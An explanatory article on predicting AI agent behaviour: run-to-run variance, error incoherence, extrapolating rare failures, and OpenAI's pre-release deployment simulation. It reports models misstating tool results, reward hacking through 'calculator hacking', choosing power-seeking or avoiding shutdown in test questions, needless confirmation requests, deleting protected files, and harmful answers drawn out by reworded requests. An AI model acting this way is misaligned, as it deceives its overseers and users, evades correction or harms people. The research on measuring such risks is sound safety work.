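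In this calculation the risk is the same at every step, but in a chaotic system the difference between runs grows. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates this growth for a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks, which have a radius R of 2 cm and are L = 5 cm apart.

1. Imagine two balls on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart.
2. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles. The angles differ by at least d/R.
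3. A bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R.
4. By the time they have travelled the 5 cm to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. If we know the ball's position to within the width of an atom, 10^−10 m, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is 5^12 × 10^−10 m, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so we can't tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only about four bounces, and quantum mechanics rules out precision much better than an atom's width. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the game further.

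*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments of this type tend to prove too much, because one could make the same arguments about humans. People do differ greatly in their skill at pinball. The calculation shows a limit on how well anyone can predict the bouncing ball, but Heninger explains that professionals rarely have to predict what it will do among the disks, because they catch it with the flippers and send it up a ramp that returns it to them.

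A coding agent is only partly like the pinball. Rounding errors change its output only when two tokens are nearly tied, and runs that diverge can converge again. An agent that writes a faulty line, sees a test fail and fixes the line may finish with the same program as one that wrote the line correctly the first time. The 37% figure is for predicting the exact path, and the final result may be much easier to predict.

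### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Results also vary a lot between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a strong agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times. So on about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

In their experiment with three runs per task, the GPT-5 agent succeeded in 57.6% of its runs and solved 45.4% of the tasks all three times. After one success, the chance that the next two runs would also succeed was therefore 0.454/0.576, or 79%. It would have been only 33% if every task had been equally hard for the agent. The same figures imply that the next run succeeded between 79% and 89% of the time after a success, and between 14% and 29% of the time after a failure. A single run is therefore good evidence of whether the next will succeed,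 but not good enough for a task that must not fail.

Some of what looks like randomness comes from vague instructions. If an instruction has two reasonable readings, the agent may follow different ones on different runs. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make the criteria for success explicit, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. They used the benchmark's grading scripts to write the clarifications. Real users have no such scripts, but they can still explain vague terms, such as what "tidy" means for a repository.

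Agents also choose different plans from run to run. The researchers extracted a plan from earlier runs and gave it to the agent for later ones. After two rounds, the GPT-5 agent solved 65% of the clarified tasks on every run. The method did not help an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose share fell from 67% to 63% after the first round and recovered to 66% after the second. The Claude agent was also the most sensitive to cosmetic changes to the desktop, which reduced the share of original tasks it solved on every run from 61% to 56%.

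### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because they contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The temperature was zero, except for reasoning models, which don't let users set it.

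The measure of repeatability is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its results are the same every time. With only five runs, the measure slightly overstates repeatability. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 rather than 0. The conference version's figures are the ones to use, because an earlier preprint contained a mistake in this calculation.

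Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those 24 months. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The consistency of results remained low for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. The agents were much more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order of those actions.

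Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" to mean whether an agent's confidence in its own work matches its success. Each agent rated its confidence after it had finished, so a user can use the rating to decide whether to check the result, but not whether to start the run. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in the Claude models. But an agent can be perfectly calibrated even if, like Anna, it gives every run the same probability. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also checked whether agents were more confident in their successes than in their failures. This improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

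The study also found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could affect success more than broken tools did. A forecaster who wants to rely on an earlier run should therefore keep the instruction's exact wording. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6 Astra. It shows that accuracy can rise a lot without much gain in consistency, but it doesn't show that today's agents are still so inconsistent.

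### The same mistake again, or a different one

Two agents can fail equally often and still differ greatly in how predictable their failures are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide an agent's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias² measures how far the agent's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the agent always makes the same mistakes and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

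Suppose two agents each answer ten four-option questions many times, and both are wrong 30% of the time. The steady agent answers the same seven questions correctly every time and always picks the same wrong option on each of the other three. The erratic agent has a 70% chance of being right on each question and a 10% chance of picking each wrong option.

We can write an answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. A wrong answer differs from the right one in two places, so its squared error is 2. Both agents therefore have an average squared error of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. On every question, the erratic agent's average answer is 0.7 for the right option and 0.1 for each of the others. Its bias² is (1 − 0.7)² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12, and the remaining 0.48 is variance.

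| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers | 30% | 30% |
| Bias² | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.48 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 80% |

After seeing one earlier run, a forecaster can tell exactly which three questions the steady agent will get wrong, and how. For the erratic agent, she can only give a 70% chance of a correct answer on each question. The erratic agent is easier to fix, though, because taking the most common of several answers will almost always give the right one. The same method would not fix the steady agent's mistakes.

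Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, mostly with at least 30 answers per question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. Their clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of the models' errors when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This partly reflects difficulty, because models reason longer about hard questions. But longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

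Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, while on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As they made the networks larger, bias fell much faster than variance.

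Averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts. However, an agent that has sent an email or deleted a database can't go back and average over several attempts. Hägele and colleagues expect that when very capable AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will often resemble industrial accidents rather than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody intended.

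### Objections to the "hot mess"

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM argues that most of the paper's experiments show incoherence staying the same or falling as models get larger. He also objects to the measure, by which a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely "incoherent" by the same measure, but he doesn't think this shows that it won't pursue goals contrary to his interests.

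Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for the accompanying blog post, parts of which he called sloppy, and revised it. He defended the paper, replying that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of its three settings and with length almost everywhere. He also thought the model in RobertM's example would be much better to face, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ from run to run. Another reply from the paper's side conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that the study was about whether errors are consistent across samples.

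RobertM is more convincing about size. Sohl-Dickstein counts two settings as support for his view, the artificial task and a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and incoherence of animals, humans, organisations and AI models. The third setting, which tested actual language models, gave the mixed result. RobertM is also right that a ratio can't show how dangerous a model is, but forecasters can still use it to estimate how much of the error will recur in the same form.

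The finding about length may also be flawed. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short argument may be able to support only one or two answers to a question, while a long one can support several. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model answered them. A forecaster could still use the correlation as a reason to trust long runs less, but she would learn little about the models from it.

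*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that much of the incoherence occurs because an agent loses track, over a long run, of information it read near the beginning. In other cases the agent never looks for the information, or it has everything it needs and still chooses badly. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the post proposes repeating the important information just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears. If the explanation is correct, some of the apparent randomness is predictable, as the deletions in long runs were for Ben.

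### Which forecasts survive the variation

A developer can measure how much random variation limits her forecasts, without understanding its causes, by running an agent twice on each of a sample of tasks. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability q, the two runs will disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Half of this, q(1 − q), is the part of the expected Brier score that remains even if she forecasts q exactly. So half the share of tasks on which the runs disagree estimates the best average score that anyone could achieve without knowing the random outcome of each run in advance.

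Two runs of the GPT-5 agent on OSWorld disagreed on 12% to 24% of the tasks, so the best possible forecasting score is between 0.06 and 0.12 (lower is better). A forecaster who knew only the agent's overall success rate would score 0.24. Knowing the task can therefore cut the score by at least half, and outcome forecasts remain useful for the many tasks that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

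Variation between runs affects forecasts of an agent's actions most. A forecast of the next command may be nearly certain, while a forecast of the hundredth is close to worthless unless the task leaves the agent little choice. Forecasts are more accurate when they predict the kinds of action but not their order, which varied most in the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

Variation between runs does little harm to forecasts of how often an agent will do something. If the agent deletes a file in 20 out of 100 runs, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4 percentage points, and four times as many runs would halve it. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) makes the same point about the weather. Nobody can predict it more than about ten days ahead, but averages from past years still give useful probabilities. The paper also warns that in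 some chaotic systems the probabilities can change unpredictably. An agent's probabilities may change whenever a developer updates the model or somebody rewords the instruction.

One clean run is weak evidence that an agent will not take a particular action. An agent that deletes a file in 20% of runs has an 80% chance of leaving it intact in a single test. If the owner needs the file to survive every run, she can use a safeguard that doesn't depend on predicting the agent's behaviour, such as write-protecting the disk.

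## A failure too rare to appear in testing

An owner who cannot write-protect the file may run more tests to find out whether the agent will delete it. If the agent keeps the file in 10,000 runs, she still can't be sure that it always will, but she can estimate an upper limit on how often it fails to. For a model that handles a billion requests, even a very low limit allows many failures.

### What a clean record shows

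Suppose the agent fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the results is 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, but even a rate of 69,000 failures in a billion uses would produce 10,000 clean runs about half the time. To lower this upper limit to one failure in a billion uses, the owner would need three billion clean runs.

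The limit applies to real use only if real use resembles the tests. It also requires the runs to be independent. Suppose the 10,000 runs were 100 runs on each of 100 repositories, and whether the agent deletes the file depends entirely on the repository. The owner has then observed only 100 independent cases, and the limit is 3%.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example of the difference in scale between testing and real use. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to help with something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in real use will contain about a hundred.

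### How close each query came to failure

Passing a test doesn't show how likely a model was to fail it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the highest-scoring token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Olmo-3-7B had the lowest share of the five models on both measures, at 0.3% and 17.9%.

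Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this hidden information to forecast failures that no test has produced. They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method works like this:

1. Draw m test queries from the same source as the n queries that the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, the model's token probabilities give p directly. Otherwise, sample many answers and count.
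3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For example, a p of one in a million gives −2.6, and a p of 50% gives 0.4.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the share S of all queries that score at least as high, which is about 1/m for the highest score and 2/m for the next.
5. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
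6. Extend the line to S = 1/n, the rarity of the worst query in use. Its score is ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
7. Convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

A straight line in these units means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time queries become ten times rarer. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the one-in-1,000 query has 10^−4. In base 10, −log p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink by a third again at each further step.

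| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries, she would almost certainly have seen no failures. According to the forecast, a million queries will probably include one that produces a failure about once in 15 attempts.

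### Why the line might be straight

The method's theoretical support comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the largest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, approaches any stable distribution as the sample grows, that distribution must be one of three types. In the Gumbel type, the share of values above x is

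S(x) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ and β set the distribution's position and spread. For large x, exp(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost exactly ε when ε is tiny. This leaves log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy that they do. A language model's error falls as a power of the computation used to train it, and searching for the worst of a growing number of queries is also a kind of optimisation.

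Even for scores of the Gumbel type, the theorem doesn't determine how far a developer can safely extend the line. For example, the largest of many normally distributed values approaches a Gumbel distribution, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the normal distribution's own tail is not straight in these units. It falls faster and faster, so a line through the top ten scores tends to give too high a forecast. If a tail falls more slowly than the line, the forecast is too low, which is more dangerous.

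### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The models under test included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most experiments, the behaviour was producing a specific sentence with harmful information, or a keyword from that sentence, because the probabilities of these outputs take little computation to calculate.

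They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical queries as well as the worst ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
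| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure over all queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, and were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a figure of 86%, which applies to misuse forecasts from about 900 queries to 90,000. The tail method underestimated the risk from the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

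The chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all n, where p is the chance that a given query produces a failure. With enough queries, this chance can be high even if every p is low. Jones and colleagues forecast it for up to 500,000 queries, which they simulated by drawing repeatedly from a set of 100,000.

An exact sentence is a poor proxy for useful instructions, because the model could give the same information in other words. The researchers therefore also sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually 100 per query, and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 when assuming that no query would be worse than the worst one in testing. A smaller error than for exact sentences was to be expected, because the probabilities were much higher and the forecasts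 reached only 10,000 queries.

In another experiment, the researchers used about 100,000 system prompts to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which it could choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. But when no test prompt had made a bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The method also lost its advantage when the researchers averaged the model's choices over ten questions. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it can act.

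These results are good evidence that the method works over two or three orders of magnitude. They can't show that it works for billions of queries, because checking such a forecast would require running them all. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue.

### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

The method requires accurate estimates of elicitation probabilities, and estimating a probability of one in 10,000 by counting takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They make an unsafe variant of the model by weakening the internal activation pattern associated with refusing. They then sample answers from the variant and weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would have written it, divided by the probability that the variant would.

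Suppose the variant gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and the original 0.01% of the time. Of 500 answers from the variant, about 100 are harmful, with an average weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is therefore 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.01%, which matches the original's rate. Sampling 500 answers from the original would most likely produce no harmful ones. In the paper's experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to produce matching estimates.

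A related technique mixes the two models' token scores in varying proportions. The logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model rises, so one can measure the rate for mixtures that fail often and extend the line to estimate the original's rate. In a trial with Qwen 3 4B, the technique distinguished harmful requests the model sometimes complied with from those it never complied with in 100,000 runs. It matched plain sampling at this task with up to 30 times fewer runs. But the comparison tested how well the technique ranks requests, and a good ranking doesn't require accurate probabilities.

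Both techniques can miss a failure that the unsafe variant rarely produces. If the variant always deletes the protected file with a command that names it, while the original is more likely to delete it through a script, samples from the variant will contain hardly any scripts, and the estimate will usually be too low. Importance sampling also has difficulty with long runs, because the weight is a product over all the tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction at every token, the weight after 1,000 tokens is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't reason at length, and left agents for later work.

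Other researchers choose queries that make the failures more frequent. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates tests on inputs where the model tends to fail and corrects for the imbalance afterwards. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, approach a rare failure in stages. They start with random prompts, keep those with the most extreme answers, make small changes to them and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, and 40% of the prompts produce the failure after three stages, the failure's probability is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 0.04%.

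This method works without access to a model's internals, and they used it to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often this happens in real use. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations uses more realistic inputs, but OpenAI notes that it measures rare failures less precisely.

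Comparing such methods requires a suitable score, since the Brier score hardly penalises a forecast of 0% for a very rare event. An alternative is the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the loss is

q/p + log(p/q) − 1

The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which makes average losses useless for comparing methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) modifies the loss so that the penalty for zero is large but finite, and compares methods on small models for events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. When underestimates and overestimates were penalised about equally, a method with less bias often did best. When underestimates were penalised much more, a method that tended to overestimate could do best. Before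 choosing an estimator, a developer therefore has to decide how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

### What the forecast takes for granted

All of these methods require someone to name the behaviour in advance and write a test that recognises it. A forecast of how often an agent will delete files doesn't cover an agent that emails them to a stranger. If a language model judges the answers, its mistakes also affect the forecast, most of all for rare behaviours. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, a judge that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false alarms for every real failure.

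The queries in use must also come from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues assume this and do not study what happens otherwise. The condition is demanding. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources can be nearly identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst queries, if the number of queries is large enough. A model that recognises tests may break the condition even if the queries are worded the same.

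Adversaries will deliberately undermine such forecasts. The attackers simulated by Jones and colleagues did not learn from refusals, but a real attacker can keep adjusting requests that nearly worked. Even harmless-looking changes may be enough to get a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without asking it to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. An attacker who tried 25 rewordings would be very likely to find that rewording, yet a forecast based on the original wording would put the chance of a harmful answer near zero.

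### A failure with a separate cause

A forecast can fail even if the queries come from the right source and nobody is attacking. Suppose an agent sometimes deletes the protected file because the project's notes have dropped out of its context. This is more likely in longer runs, so the elicitation probabilities rise smoothly with run length, and their tail may well be straight. Now suppose that, because of an accident in its training, the agent also deletes every file in any folder called "old", and that one repository in 100,000 keeps its protected file in such a folder.

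Let ε be the share of these repositories. The share of all repositories with a score above ψ is

S(ψ) = (1 − ε) S₁(ψ) + ε S₂(ψ)

where S₁ describes the ordinary repositories and S₂ those with the folder. A test on 1,000 repositories has a 99% chance of including none with the folder. All ten of the highest scores then come from S₁, and the line describes S₁ alone. The test results would be exactly the same if the agent never deleted anything from such folders, just as the hospital's records fitted both models of the medical AI. Better estimates of the same 1,000 probabilities would not help.

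Among a million repositories, about ten will have the folder, and the agent will delete the file in all of them. If the ordinary repositories follow the table above, the forecast gives the worst of the million a 6.5% chance of deletion, when the true figure is 100%. The 3/n limit is much less precise, but it remains correct here because it assumes nothing about the shape of the tail. If the 1,000 test runs produced no deletions, it allows up to 3,000 deletions in a million, including deletions from causes nobody has thought of.

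Forecasts based on real prompts seem to have a similar problem. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the tail method to user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast made from 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60. This doesn't prove that a separate kind of prompt was responsible, because forecasts would also be too low if the tail curved towards higher probabilities than the method assumes.

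The proposed remedy is to train the model until its worst failures fall on the line used to forecast them. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks far rarer. An early version without safeguards also improved the forecast, but it raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%, because making the model leak more readily was one way to make it predictable. The method also needs examples of the rare prompts during training, so it can't help with a cause that nobody has found.

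Developers can look for such causes by searching for inputs that make the model fail. A search could turn up the folder called "old" after a few hundred attempts, whereas random testing would need about 300,000 repositories for a 95% chance of including one with such a folder. The search would not show how many users have such a folder, but the developer could count them without running the agent.

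## A forecast made before release and checked afterwards

Methods for forecasting rare failures need test queries like those the model will receive in use. A company that already has a model on the market can get plenty of these from what people have asked it. In June, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced Deployment Simulation, a forecasting method the company built on this idea. In July, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the method's forecasts in detail with how the released models behaved.

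### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the candidate, the new model that the company may release, write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, write instructions for a grader, another language model that decides whether a reply shows it. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
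5. After the release, apply the same grader to the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

Like the engineer who ran a copy of her agent to predict its behaviour, the developer runs the model itself, so she doesn't need to understand why it misbehaves. But she runs it in a sample of past situations rather than the exact one it will face, so she can predict how often it will fabricate a fact but not in which conversation.

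### What OpenAI registered, and when

OpenAI tested the method on 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. It forecast their rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it released in March 2026, and made retrospective forecasts for earlier models in the GPT-5 series. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

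Researchers register a forecast by filing it in a public archive before they know the outcome, so that they can't change it unnoticed. OpenAI filed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March, before the release. *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published the day before, gave one example, an estimate that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations in 100,000. OpenAI expected the real violation rate to be lower because other safeguards would also apply. The grader later counted 63 in 100,000.

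After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and, on 20 April, registered the new forecasts used in the main results. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so hindsight can't have influenced these forecasts, but the model had already been in use for weeks. The original forecasts had done slightly worse on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

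After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found mistakes in the rival forecasts they were using for comparison. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 in 100,000 instead of 268. Correcting the mistakes made the rival forecasts look better, and the paper reports the corrected comparison.

### How close the forecasts came

The median error was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour's real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with this error would be either 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Over ten million replies, the developer would expect 1,500 or 670 failures and get 1,000. OpenAI warns that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

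Across 60 pairs of a behaviour and a model, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are always much more common than others, so a forecaster who repeated the old model's rates would also get much of this right. Comparing the forecasts with the old rates is therefore a better test. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies.

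| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools' results three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it also predicted that calculator hacking, which involves misusing a search tool, would nearly disappear. Instead, calculator hacking became three times as common, which was 21 times the predicted rate.

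Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation beat the old rates 11 times, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues used a proper scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the observed counts. For rare behaviours, a forecast of p when the real rate is q costs about

q ln(q/p) + p − q

more than a perfect forecast. With rates per 100,000, the simulation's forecast about tools cost only 0.2 points, while the old rate would have cost 98. For fabricated facts, the simulation cost 105 points and the old rate 5, a loss slightly larger than the gain on tools. Calculator hacking added another 73 points for the simulation, compared with 17 for the old rate. A few bad misses can therefore outweigh many modest improvements, especially on common behaviours, because the same proportional error costs more when q is larger.

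The other baseline was a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already used when deciding whether to release a model. This comparison covered only disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7, about as good as a coin toss. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

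OpenAI emphasises the large changes because they matter most for a decision about release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the old rates on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed this much, but on only 3 of the other 9. However, nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change this much. A developer can see only the changes that the simulation predicts, and for calculator hacking it predicted a large change in the wrong direction.

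### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from real use, or because people talk to the new model differently from the old one. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed its own conversations with GPT-5.4. In this replay, the conversations and the model are both the right ones, so any difference from the real rate must come from the simulation. The total error is then the product of two parts:

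forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay rate) × (replay rate / real rate)

A forecast may look accurate because two larger errors partly cancel. Suppose a behaviour's real rate is 20 in 100,000, the replay of the new conversations gives 10, and the original forecast from the old conversations was 15. The simulation halves the rate, and using the old conversations instead of the new ones raises it by half, so the forecast is too low by only a quarter.

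Imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the simulation was imperfect mainly because it generated replies with different software from that used to serve real users. The team says it has since fixed this, but only another round of forecasts can show whether the large errors have gone.

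Changes in what users ask can also cause forecasting errors. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when OpenAI replaced that model with the next. Williams and colleagues sampled old conversations from a long period, and now think the most recent ones might work better. They can't be sure, because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time.

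Separating the errors this way requires conversations with the new model, so it works only after release. Before then, a developer can still learn something by replaying the old model's past conversations with that same model and comparing the results with its real record. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) did this with GPT-5.4 and warned that the estimates sometimes had "significant biases". All these models were also similar products. If a new model's abilities attract new kinds of requests, conversations with the old model may be as poor a guide to the new one's behaviour as the hospital's records were to patients on the second drug.

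### Finding a failure nobody had listed

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had performed a search. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training without doing what the reward was for. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

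When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, an automated search of the replies found calculator hacking, so the method could have revealed the behaviour before users encountered it. Unlike most methods for forecasting rare failures, this search doesn't require anyone to name the failure in advance. The older conversations didn't need to contain examples, because the new model produced the behaviour itself. However, the researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the search, and it was relatively common. They describe the result as limited evidence that the search would find other failures.

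Before GPT-5.4's release, the researchers registered an exclusion forecast that no new kind of misalignment would occur in ChatGPT more often than about once in 35,000 replies. After the release, they searched roughly 700,000 real conversations and found none. This supports the forecast only if the search detects every new kind of misalignment that occurs at least ten times in the sample, which the researchers assumed.

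### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its commands have effects. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would delete a protected file in yesterday's repository. If she gives the model access to the live system, it may delete the file during the test. If its commands do nothing, it will soon notice, and she will learn little about how it behaves in real use.

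OpenAI's solution was to have another language model invent the results of the commands. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex. They gave the simulating model several sources to draw on:

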